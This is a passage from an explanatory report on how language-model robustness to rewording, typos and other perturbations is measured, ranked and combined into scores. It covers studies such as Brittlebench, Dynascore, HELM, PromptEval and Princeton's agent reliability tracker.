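| Estimated accuracy after rewording | 0.98 |
| Estimated points of accuracy lost after rewording | 0.56 |
| Average of the three robustness ratios | 0.31 |
| Prompt robustness ratio | 0.12 |

The same test results therefore support three different conclusions. Accurate agents remain the most accurate after rewording, which is why HELM's worst-case scores followed accuracy so closely. Accurate agents lose more points than weak agents, which have fewer to lose. They keep about the same proportion of their accuracy as weak agents.

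Which measure matters depends on the decision. A business that wants the most successful agent for casually worded requests should compare accuracy after rewording. Ordinary accuracy predicts this well across the full range of agents, whose accuracies run from 17% to 80%, but less well among agents with similar accuracy. Two agents in the tracker have accuracies of 52.8% and 50.3%, but their prompt ratios are 0.76 and 0.96, so after rewording the first would succeed about 40% of the time and the second about 48%.

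With only 15 agents, the correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.71, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The agents come from three companies, and several are successive versions of the same product line, so they aren't fully independent. Most scores on two of the three ratios are close to 1, which leaves little variation for accuracy to explain.

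These figures don't contradict the 92.4% result, because the two studies differ in almost every respect:

- Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested short answers to set questions, while the tracker's agents carry out longer tasks with tools.
- Output consistency looks for any change over 24 versions of a question. A robustness ratio compares two averages, so an agent that gains as many tasks as it loses has a perfect score.
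- The 54 pairs cover six datasets of very different difficulty and only open-weight models. The tracker has one row per agent and only closed models.

The first study mainly shows which tasks models are steady on, and the second shows whether better agents are steadier on a given set of tasks. Models can be steadier on easy tasks even if better agents are not noticeably steadier than weaker ones on the same set.

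The paper behind the tracker, by Rabanser and colleagues, offers some support for both views. It names robustness on GAIA as one of the few measures that clearly improved with newer and more accurate models. It also reports that robustness barely depends on task difficulty, but a chart caption notes an exception for prompt robustness, the ratio closest to what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured.

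### If models become accurate enough

Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a perfect model, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition and can truthfully claim to be certain every time. They compare such an agent to a classifier with no errors, which can't make more errors about one group of people than another.

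But they call the argument "practically vacuous" because they expect agents to remain far from perfect on benchmarks, since researchers write harder ones as models improve. As long as agents make mistakes, one may fail on the same tasks every time while an equally accurate one fails on different tasks in each run.

The concession in this reply is broader than it needs to be for robustness. An agent with perfect accuracy on the original wording may do worse on another wording, so its robustness ratio could still be 0.6. The objection holds only if accuracy is also perfect on the changed inputs, and a tester has to run those inputs to find out.

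A robustness figure can also suggest a remedy that accuracy doesn't. A model that answers a question correctly in some wordings but not in others often has the knowledge it needs. Faghih and colleagues found that having models reword questions recovered some of this knowledge and improved their performance. Rewording would presumably do little for an equally accurate model that gets the same questions wrong in every wording.

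The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both expect a model that has mastered a task to behave consistently, and both accept that models with equal accuracy can differ in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues emphasise old tasks on which models now make few errors, while Rabanser and colleagues emphasise new ones on which even the best agent in the tracker fails a fifth of the time. Sorting film reviews is closer to the old tasks, and changing airline bookings is closer to the new ones.

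Researchers still disagree about how high accuracy has to be before it can replace a robustness test. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues refer to "extremely strong task performance" but don't give a threshold. Their film-review results suggest that 97% accuracy is too low for uses where every answer has to be the same, though it may be high enough where an occasional change does little harm.

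## Whether the aspects of robustness are distinct from one another

Tolerance of typing errors and tolerance of rewording have separate names, but they may not be separate properties of a model. If every model that handled one well also handled the other well, a single test would be enough. Three kinds of evidence would show that two aspects are distinct:

- Models rank differently on them, by more than chance would explain.
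- A remedy for one leaves the other unchanged.
- Improving one makes the other worse.

The average difficulty of two tests doesn't show whether they measure distinct aspects of robustness. Heavy misspelling may lower every model's accuracy more than light misspelling does without testing anything new. Two tests can also be equally difficult on average and still measure different things, just as a class can have the same average mark in French and physics even if different pupils do well in each.

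### Do light changes all act alike?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that different perturbations are largely equivalent and mostly just add noise. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among possible causes, in this case the template, the number of worked examples, the noise and the temperature. They found no statistically significant effect on accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of cause and dataset. Noise had a significant effect in four of the six datasets, but no cause explained more than about 0.5% of the variance.

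That percentage sounds smaller than it is. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and most of the variance arises because some questions are harder than others. If half the answers come from each of two settings, with accuracies \(p_1\) and \(p_2\) and an average of \(p\), the setting explains a share

\[
\eta^2 = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,p(1-p)}.
\]

For accuracies of 76% and 70%, this is 0.0036/0.788, or just under 0.5%. A six-point loss would therefore count as a tiny effect.

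The analysis also averages results over all nine models. Suppose that replacing spaces with tabs lowers model X's score by ten points and leaves model Y's unchanged, while a new template does the opposite. Both changes reduce the average score by five points, so they look equivalent, even though the order of the two models by robustness is reversed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report the overall effect of each setting but not whether it differed between models.

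Gains and losses on individual questions can also cancel out. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, avoid this by splitting the variance differently. If \(Y\) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, \(D\) is the question and \(P\) is the version of the prompt, then

\[
\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].
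\]

The first term reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the result on the same question changes. If a model gets half the questions right in one wording and only the other half right in another, its accuracy is 50% both times and \(\eta^2\) is zero, but the second term makes up all the variance. Romanou and colleagues found that the second term can account for up to half of a model's variance. Some of that may be random variation, because they ran each version only once.

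In the ToRR benchmark, too, no perturbation was consistently harder than the rest, but this finding is also about average difficulty. *RobustExplain* (2026), which tests models that explain recommendations, offers better evidence that robustness is a single underlying quality. Llama 3.1 70B was more robust than the smaller models under every type of change and at every severity, though its overall score was only slightly higher than the runner-up's (0.532 against 0.519).

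These studies mostly use meaning-preserving changes, so they can't show whether a model that tolerates a new template will also notice an added "not".

### How models rank under different changes

*Brittlebench* allows a direct comparison of rankings. Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group, the table gives the accuracy lost under the most harmful change, averaged over the benchmarks.

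| Loss of accuracy (%) | Typing and spacing errors | Characters added at start or end | Extra text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
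| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 lost the least from added characters and by far the most from paraphrasing. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing from paraphrasing but came last in the other three columns. Spearman's correlations calculated from the table for the six pairs of columns range from −0.48 to 0.38, so a model's rank in one column poorly predicts its rank in another.

But eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Seven of them lost 1.2% or less from paraphrasing, so their order in that column may be mostly chance. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses might be smaller in normal use.

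Models' robustness to one change seems to be more closely related to their robustness to another when the changes are similar. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models with two kinds of rewording, one that changed the words and one that changed the sentence structure. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy from both, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 between size and loss. On SQuAD, larger models lost less when the sentence structure changed (−0.79). Which models were robust therefore depended heavily on the task. Kodavali and Singh likewise found that one kind of misspelling hurt Phi-3.5-mini most on MMLU and Phi-4 most on MuSR.

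The type of question matters as well. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about beliefs, such as items from the World Values Survey. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Since belief questions have no correct answer, they measured how often a model gave its own most common answer. If \(n_i(y)\) of the \(N_i\) versions of question \(i\) received answer \(y\), the consistency is

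\[
C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},
\]

so a model that agrees with a statement in six of eight versions scores 0.75.

| Change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| New layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
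| New order of options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Replacing words with synonyms had almost the same effect on both types of question, while changing the layout made answers to belief questions much less consistent. A tester who tried only synonyms would have missed this difference. Statistical tests also showed that the effect of a change depended on the model. This supports treating the aspects separately, although the same result can occur when models rank in the same order under each change and only the gaps between them vary.

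The figures for option order are doubtful. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched new labels to the original options, but not whether they did the same after shuffling. If they compared only the letters, a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent. Their tables also contain a mistake, because the test results for each dataset across all models are identical to those for Gemma alone.

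In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered Wikipedia passages in six ways and gave them to six small models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. Replacing 30% of characters at random made GPT-2's continuation of the text differ most from its original continuation, with a score of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 30% of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, scored only 0.58, but GPT-2 assigned the lowest probability to the resulting text. The six changes also had different effects on the model's internal representations.

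Chan and colleagues describe these as distinguishable profiles that are only partly consistent across models. Part of the difference comes from how much of the text is altered, since replacing 30% of characters puts at least one error in about 83% of five-letter words. In one comparison, GPT-2, which dates from 2019, was more robust than Qwen2.5 to replaced tokens and less robust to shuffled ones. That would be a real difference in ranking, but the two model families split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't fully comparable. The study also didn't measure accuracy on any task.

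### Four methods of testing in 2023

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, compared whole methods of testing, using more than 20 models that are now obsolete. The methods gave different impressions of how robust the models were:

- **Data from a new source** often caused little trouble. For 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model with over 90% accuracy lost no more than three points.
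- **CheckList tests** exposed more weaknesses. Models that detect duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but one scored only 51% on CheckList. Larger models generally did better, yet on several individual tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next.
- **Contrast sets** showed that Flan-T5-11B was much less reliable across small edits than its ordinary scores suggested. It was more accurate than the models of 2020 on almost every dataset, but not always more consistent.
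- **Adversarial attacks** seemed to defeat almost any model.

The methods gave conflicting results even within natural language inference. Models trained on one dataset did well on sentence pairs from some other sources, but the best scores on ANLI, a dataset people wrote to fool models, were only 50% to 66%. However, ANLI may be harder, and the four methods covered different tasks and models, so robustness doesn't explain all of the conflict.

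Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues distrust the adversarial results because the attacks often changed the correct answer, and a simple detector caught many of the remaining altered texts. On natural language inference, three of the five attack programs they tried changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same and the detector missed the change, the success rate of TextFooler, a program that swaps words, fell from 94.9% to 6% against GPT-2 XL.

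The 6% figure makes the model look more robust than it is. The detector had trained on TextFooler's output, and GPT-4, which judged whether the correct answer had changed, was wrong an estimated 10% to 20% of the time. A detector also protects the system without making the model behind it more robust.

### Whether a remedy carries over

Training can separate aspects more clearly than rankings do. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, used a RoBERTa model that judges whether a statement follows from a table of facts. They trained it further on 500 examples of one kind of change, then tested it on all five kinds: typing errors, paraphrases, and edits to negation, numbers and places. In their examples, typing errors and paraphrases leave the correct label unchanged, while the other three reverse it.

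| Accuracy (%) after extra training on | Ordinary test | Typing errors | Paraphrase | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Typing errors | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrase | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
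| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

Training on either numbers or places helped almost as much with the other, so these two look like one aspect of robustness. Training on negation added 25 points on negation but hardly affected numbers or places, so negation is a separate aspect.

Accuracy on typing errors and paraphrases closely followed accuracy on the ordinary test in all six rows. This fits the view of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that tolerance of slight changes comes with competence at the task. The ten-point fall on typing errors after training on numbers doesn't show a specific conflict between the two, because ordinary accuracy fell by about as much.

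Other studies disagree on how well a remedy for one kind of attack or perturbation works against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while a combination of methods worked better. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024), prompts written by a program to withstand one class of perturbation did only slightly worse under another. Adjusting a prompt may have had fewer side effects because it is a much lighter intervention than retraining a model.

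### When tolerance conflicts with sensitivity

Training on paraphrases improved the RoBERTa model's ordinary accuracy slightly but lowered its accuracy on negation by six points. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a general reason why such losses can happen. Let \(O(x)\) be the true label of an input \(x\), and let

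\[
\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta) \neq O(x)\}
\]

be the size of the smallest change \(\Delta\) that alters it. If a developer trains a model to ignore all changes up to a size \(\varepsilon\) greater than \(\varepsilon^*\), the model will also ignore some that matter. If \(\varepsilon\) is smaller than \(\varepsilon^*\), larger but harmless changes can still mislead it.

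We can measure the size of a change to a text by counting the words added, removed or replaced. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" takes one edit and reverses the opinion, while rewording the sentence as "I did not enjoy this film" takes several edits and keeps the opinion. A model whose prediction never changes after a one-word edit must therefore miss the reversal, and its prediction may still wrongly change after the rewording.

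The conflict arises because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A perfect classifier would make neither mistake, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the task.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, one model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer under any change up to a certain size. They then made changes within that limit to turn one digit into another. The model agreed with people about the digit in 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

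In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar conflict in language models. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference in two ways. The first attack substitutes synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer. The second replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. For example, BERT still labeled two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

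| Successful attacks (%) | BERT, synonyms | BERT, opposites | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced training | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER, which randomly swaps in synonyms throughout training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made both models worse at detecting opposites. A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training, improved robustness to synonym attacks and barely affected the detection of opposites. The balanced method, which trains a model to treat synonyms as similar and opposites as different, reduced both kinds of failure with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Improving one kind of robustness therefore doesn't have to worsen the other.

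Some of the successful attacks with opposites may not be real failures. Chen, Ji and Evans point out that changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" doesn't matter if the rest of the sentence still supports the conclusion. Such cases could inflate all the figures for opposites, but they don't easily explain why SAFER raised them.

Evidence from newer models is weaker. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered versions of 50 programming exercises. After ten rounds of deletions, 85% of the programs still passed the original tests. When a key word was changed, for example from "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing. Ismailov and Asanova say the deletions removed 90% of the text, but they describe removing 10% of the remaining text in each round, which would leave about 35%.

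The models relied heavily on the name of the function they had to write, which often described the original exercise. When a neutral name replaced it, the pass rate after the deletions fell to 65%, and the share of programs that stopped passing after a key word changed rose to 66%. Tolerance of missing text seems to have fallen while sensitivity to meaning rose. But any program that failed the original tests counted as a response to the new word, even if it was simply broken, so both changes may have occurred only because hiding the name made the exercises harder. Running each program on tests written for the altered exercise would distinguish the two explanations.

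## Separate figures or one combined score

A tester who compares two models on half a dozen measures of robustness may find that each model does better on some of them. The tester can publish a robustness profile, which is a table of the separate figures next to accuracy, or combine them into one score. A profile keeps the detail but may leave the reader unable to choose between the models. A single score ranks them clearly, but somebody must first decide how many points of accuracy a quality such as tolerance of rewording is worth.

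### Why combine at all

A buyer has to pick one model, and a leaderboard has to list models in some order. Ranking by accuracy alone is also a choice of weights, since it gives every other quality a weight of zero. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) object that few users have those preferences. Such a ranking gives little help to an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model with 80% accuracy.

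Ranking search systems by accuracy alone can hide large differences in cost. In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) compared two systems that were about one point apart in accuracy. They estimated that the more accurate one cost $3.08 per million queries and the other $0.07. They recommend Dynascore, Ma and colleagues' combined score, because it covers several qualities, still gives a full ranking, and makes explicit whose priorities the ranking reflects.

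### How Dynascore works

The Dynaboard platform runs every submitted model on the same hardware and measures accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. For robustness, the TextFlint toolkit adds typing errors and small paraphrases, and the score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same. The fairness test works the same way but swaps gendered words and names.

These measures have different units, so they can't simply be added up. Ma and colleagues convert each one into points of accuracy. They sort the \(n\) models by accuracy and look at each pair of neighbours. If \(M(x_i)\) is the score of model \(x_i\) on some measure and \(a(x_i)\) is its accuracy, the rate of exchange is

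\[
r_M = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{a(x_i)-a(x_{i+1})}\right| .
\]

If neighbouring models differ on average by half a gigabyte of memory for each point of accuracy, every gigabyte saved counts as two points. The combined score is then

\[
\mathrm{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{r_M},
\]

where the weights \(w_M\) add up to 1 and the rate for accuracy itself is 1. By default accuracy gets half the weight and the other four measures get an eighth each. Users can change the weights, and the leaderboard reorders itself at once.

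Ma and colleagues published figures for seven sentiment classifiers. Applying the formula to all the measures reproduces the seven published Dynascores to within one point. The formula gives a rate of about 1.09 points of robustness per point of accuracy. The table uses this rate to combine only accuracy and robustness for a large model, a small fast one, and a program that gives every text the same label.

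| | Accuracy (F1) | Robustness | Robustness, converted | Score with equal weights | Score with 75% on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |
| FastText | 53.3 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| Same label every time | 35.9 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 |

DeBERTa leads the constant program by about ten points with equal weights, but trails it by four when robustness gets three quarters of the weight. The constant program gets a perfect robustness score because its predictions never change, and Dynascore includes no sensitivity test that would penalize this. Even under the default weights, it scored slightly higher than FastText (57.9 against 57.4), although FastText is 17 points more accurate. Ma and colleagues gave accuracy half the weight partly to keep such programs from ranking high.

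In the paper's demonstration, shifting weight to speed and memory raised FastText from last place to third, above three much more accurate models, T5, ALBERT and BERT. The paper presents this as the system working as intended, which is fair if the user needs a small, fast model.

The rates are harder to defend than the weights. Ma and colleagues interpret them as the amount of robustness that developers as a group gave up for another point of accuracy. But ALBERT beat BERT on both, so nobody gave up anything. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, and this pair contributes the largest of the six slopes in the average. The rate also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. Without the constant program it would be 0.91 instead of 1.09, so every other model's robustness would count for more. Ma and colleagues call the rates a starting point and advise against comparing Dynascores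 between tasks, since each task has its own rates.

### What an average hides

Rabanser and colleagues didn't need exchange rates, because all their reliability metrics already run from 0 to 1. They first combine the metrics within each dimension:

\[
\begin{aligned}
\text{Consistency} &= \tfrac13\Big(C_{\text{out}} + \tfrac12\big(C^{d}_{\text{traj}}+C^{s}_{\text{traj}}\big) + C_{\text{res}}\Big),\\
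\text{Predictability} &= P_{\text{brier}},\\
\text{Robustness} &= \tfrac13\big(R_{\text{fault}}+R_{\text{env}}+R_{\text{prompt}}\big).
\end{aligned}
\]

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the three results. The two measures of an agent's actions count as one component of the consistency score so that they don't outweigh the other measures.

Two of the agents in Princeton's tracker have the same overall score but quite different profiles:

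| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-ranked agent | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Eleventh-ranked agent | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The tenth-ranked agent leads the other by 0.80 to 0.79 if the weight of robustness is doubled, but trails by 0.72 to 0.76 if the weight of predictability is doubled instead. An airline whose customers write carelessly might prefer to give robustness more weight, while one whose staff check only the doubtful cases might prefer to favor predictability.

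Equal weights also don't give the three dimensions equal influence. Across the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 but robustness only from 0.84 to 0.99, so predictability affects the ranking more. The Brier score, in turn, depends heavily on accuracy. As a result, the overall score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy (calculated from the tracker's table), while the average of the three robustness ratios has a correlation of only 0.31. Someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that reliability tests add little information beyond accuracy, because the average hides how much robustness differs from it.

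Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because safety failures are rare and can be severe. They argue that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look excellent on average. In the tracker's figures, all 15 agents score higher on safety than on overall reliability, so including safety would have raised every agent's score.

The separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are:

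\[
\text{Safety} = 1 - (1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).
\]

Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, always with the highest severity, and another does so in 4% of its tasks, always with the lowest. Both score 0.99, since 1 − 0.01 × 1 and 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 are equal. An airline would probably prefer four wrongly worded emails to one deleted database. The tracker shows the two parts separately, so a careful reader can tell such agents apart.

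Rabanser and colleagues propose treating safety as a hard constraint. An organisation could set minimum scores for safety and consistency, and keep an agent in a supervised trial until it meets them. Unlike a weighted average, minimum scores don't let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. But someone has to choose each minimum, and an agent that narrowly misses it may be almost as safe as one that narrowly passes.

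### Ranking without rates of exchange

Some comparisons need neither weights nor minimum scores. In the figures that Santhanam and colleagues collected, the search system PLAID ColBERTv2 was both more accurate than ANCE (39.4 against 33.0) and cheaper ($4.03 against $10.20 per million queries), so no weighting of accuracy and cost could favour ANCE. But BT-SPLADE-L scored 38.0 and cost $0.45, so choosing between it and PLAID ColBERTv2 depends on whether 1.4 points of accuracy are worth an extra $3.58 per million queries. Comparing profiles can shorten a list of candidates, but it rarely leaves only one.

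Another method is to count wins. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor to the original HELM benchmark, ranked models by mean win rate. This is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests. It works even if the tests have different units, but it ignores the size of each win and depends on who else is competing. Here is an invented example:

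| | Original questions | Reworded questions | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 89% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 89.5% | 50% | – | 0.25 |

A and B tie, but adding C to the comparison puts A ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. A's one-point lead on the original questions also counts as much as B's twenty-point lead on the reworded ones.

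Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced the win rate with the mean score in *HELM Capabilities* for these two reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score, 0.679, but other models beat it on four of the five tests. It led mainly because of its score on competition mathematics, so a buyer with no interest in mathematics might well have done better with another model.

### A report for one task

A robustness profile can be fairly short. In an invented example, a language model sorts 1,000 messages to an airline into refunds, booking changes and other matters. The tester writes four altered versions of each message or its prompt, then runs the original and each altered version three times. The tester also edits 200 messages so that the correct category changes, for example by turning "I want a refund" into "I don't want a refund, just a later flight".

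| Measure | Result | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original messages (1,000) | 90.0% | ±1.9 |
| Accuracy, messages with a negation (100) | 72.0% | ±8.8 |
| Accuracy, messages without one (900) | 92.0% | ±1.8 |
| Typing errors | Ratio 0.97 (accuracy down 2.7 points) | ±1.6 |
| Rewording | Ratio 0.95 (accuracy down 4.5 points) | ±1.9 |
| Irrelevant remark added | Ratio 0.98 (accuracy down 1.8 points) | ±1.4 |
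| New prompt template | Ratio 0.99 (accuracy down 0.9 points) | ±1.4 |
| Accuracy after meaning-changing edits (200) | 75.0% | ±6.0 |
| Same answer in all three runs of the original | 95% | ±1.4 |
| Output consistency over all five versions, first run | 81% | ±2.4 |

The margins for accuracy \(p\) on \(N\) messages, and for the accuracy lost after a change, are

\[
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N},
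\]

where \(s_d\) is the standard deviation of the differences between a message's score before and after the change. For the new template, \(s_d\) might be 0.22, which gives 1.96 × 0.22/√1,000, or 1.4 points. \(N\) is 1,000 and not 3,000, because running a message three times doesn't add a new message to the sample.

From this table, the airline can tell that rewording lowers accuracy, but the drop from the new template could be due to chance. The model is clearly weak on negation, but how weak is uncertain, and the tester would need about 400 messages with negation to halve the margin of error. The model's answers to 5% of the messages vary even when nothing has changed, so the alterations don't cause all of the inconsistency across versions.

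The airline can still combine some of these figures if it knows how often its customers send each kind of message. If 60% of messages resemble the originals, 25% contain typing errors and 15% have unusual wording, the expected accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.25 × 87.3% + 0.15 × 85.5%, or about 88.7%. The airline doesn't have to decide how much one figure is worth relative to another, because all three are accuracies and the weights are shares of real messages. The calculation does assume that every mistake is equally serious.

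### The cost, and a way to reduce it

The number of answers a tester needs is

\[
\text{items} \times \text{versions} \times \text{runs}.
\]

The airline report takes 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 15,000 answers, plus 200 × 3 = 600 for the edited messages. A single accuracy score would have taken 1,000. Testing agents takes even more work because every task involves many steps. Rabanser and colleagues used 191 tasks, so the five repeated runs and five rewordings come to 1,910 attempts for each model, before any tests with faults or new formats.

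*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which reduces the work of testing a model with many prompt templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 templates on all of them would take 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval estimates the results from a small share of those answers, using the same method by which examiners compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

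1. A program chooses pairs of templates and questions, so that every template and every question gets roughly the same number of trials.
2. It gives each template \(i\) a helpfulness value \(\theta_i\) and each question \(j\) a difficulty \(\beta_j\), choosing the values that best fit the observed answers. The estimated chance of a right answer is

\[
\hat\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_i-\hat\beta_j)}} .
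\]

3. For each template, it adds the observed results \(Y_{ij}\) on the tested questions \(\mathcal{J}_i\) to the predictions for the rest, and divides by the total number of questions \(J\):

\[
\hat S_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\in \mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\notin \mathcal{J}_i}\hat\mu_{ij}\right).
\]

4. It sorts the estimated accuracies of all the templates to find the median and the best and worst cases.

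For example, suppose a template has been tried on four of ten questions, with three right answers, and the predictions for the other six add up to 4.2. Its estimated accuracy is (3 + 4.2)/10, or 72%. More elaborate versions of PromptEval also use a template's wording or layout to estimate how helpful it is, so the estimate can draw on results from similar templates.

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the spread of MMLU scores over 100 prompt templates with about as many answers as two ordinary tests, or 2% of the full number. Their method, PromptEval, did much better than averaging each template's few observed results. The median needed the fewest answers, while the extremes usually needed more. That is inconvenient because the 5th percentile, which Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using to represent users who know nothing about writing prompts, matters most for a consumer product.

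Maia Polo and colleagues collected the full results for 15 open models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, accuracy varied little with the prompt template, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct always came first. But within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. The stable overall score could therefore mislead a company that needs a model for one subject. LLM judges were similarly sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini 100 different judging prompts, its ranking of four models of similar ability changed in 36% of them.

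PromptEval can't replace the whole profile. It treats a helpful template as helpful for every question, so it can't represent a template that helps on half the questions and hurts on the other half. It estimates the spread of average scores but not how many individual answers change. The tester also still has to choose the templates.

### What leaderboards publish now

HELM, the best-known attempt to report robustness next to accuracy, has mostly stopped doing so. The original benchmark altered its test items to measure robustness, but HELM Lite dropped the alterations in 2023. Liang and colleagues explained that the robustness metrics, "at least the simple ones" in the original, had correlated well with accuracy. They also dropped calibration because many newer models' probabilities were no longer available. Dropping robustness made room for tests of medicine, law and translation. But the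 correlation was measured on 30 now-obsolete models with a worst-case score that overlaps with accuracy, so it is weak evidence that a robustness test of a current model would be redundant.

HELM Capabilities, from 2025, gives each of 22 models one score on each of five tests, and none of the scores measures robustness. GPQA's official scoring program was itself fragile. It missed correct answers when a model put the letter in bold or added a full stop, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the part that extracts the answer.

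HELM's leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, and volunteers have maintained its software since June 1, 2026, according to the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs HELM. Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists a leaderboard for ToRR, which measures robustness to table formats.

Other organisations publish more. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* (unrelated to the natural-hazards framework of the same name) runs each model several times in equivalent set-ups. It reports the range of accuracy and, separately, how often the predictions agree, whether or not they are correct. Princeton's tracker shows all twelve reliability metrics next to accuracy and the overall score, so readers who disagree with the average can ignore it. Rabanser and colleagues note that agent benchmarks still typically report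 one accuracy figure from one run. They hope model developers will begin to publish reliability profiles too, but warn that a developer could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

### What EU law will require

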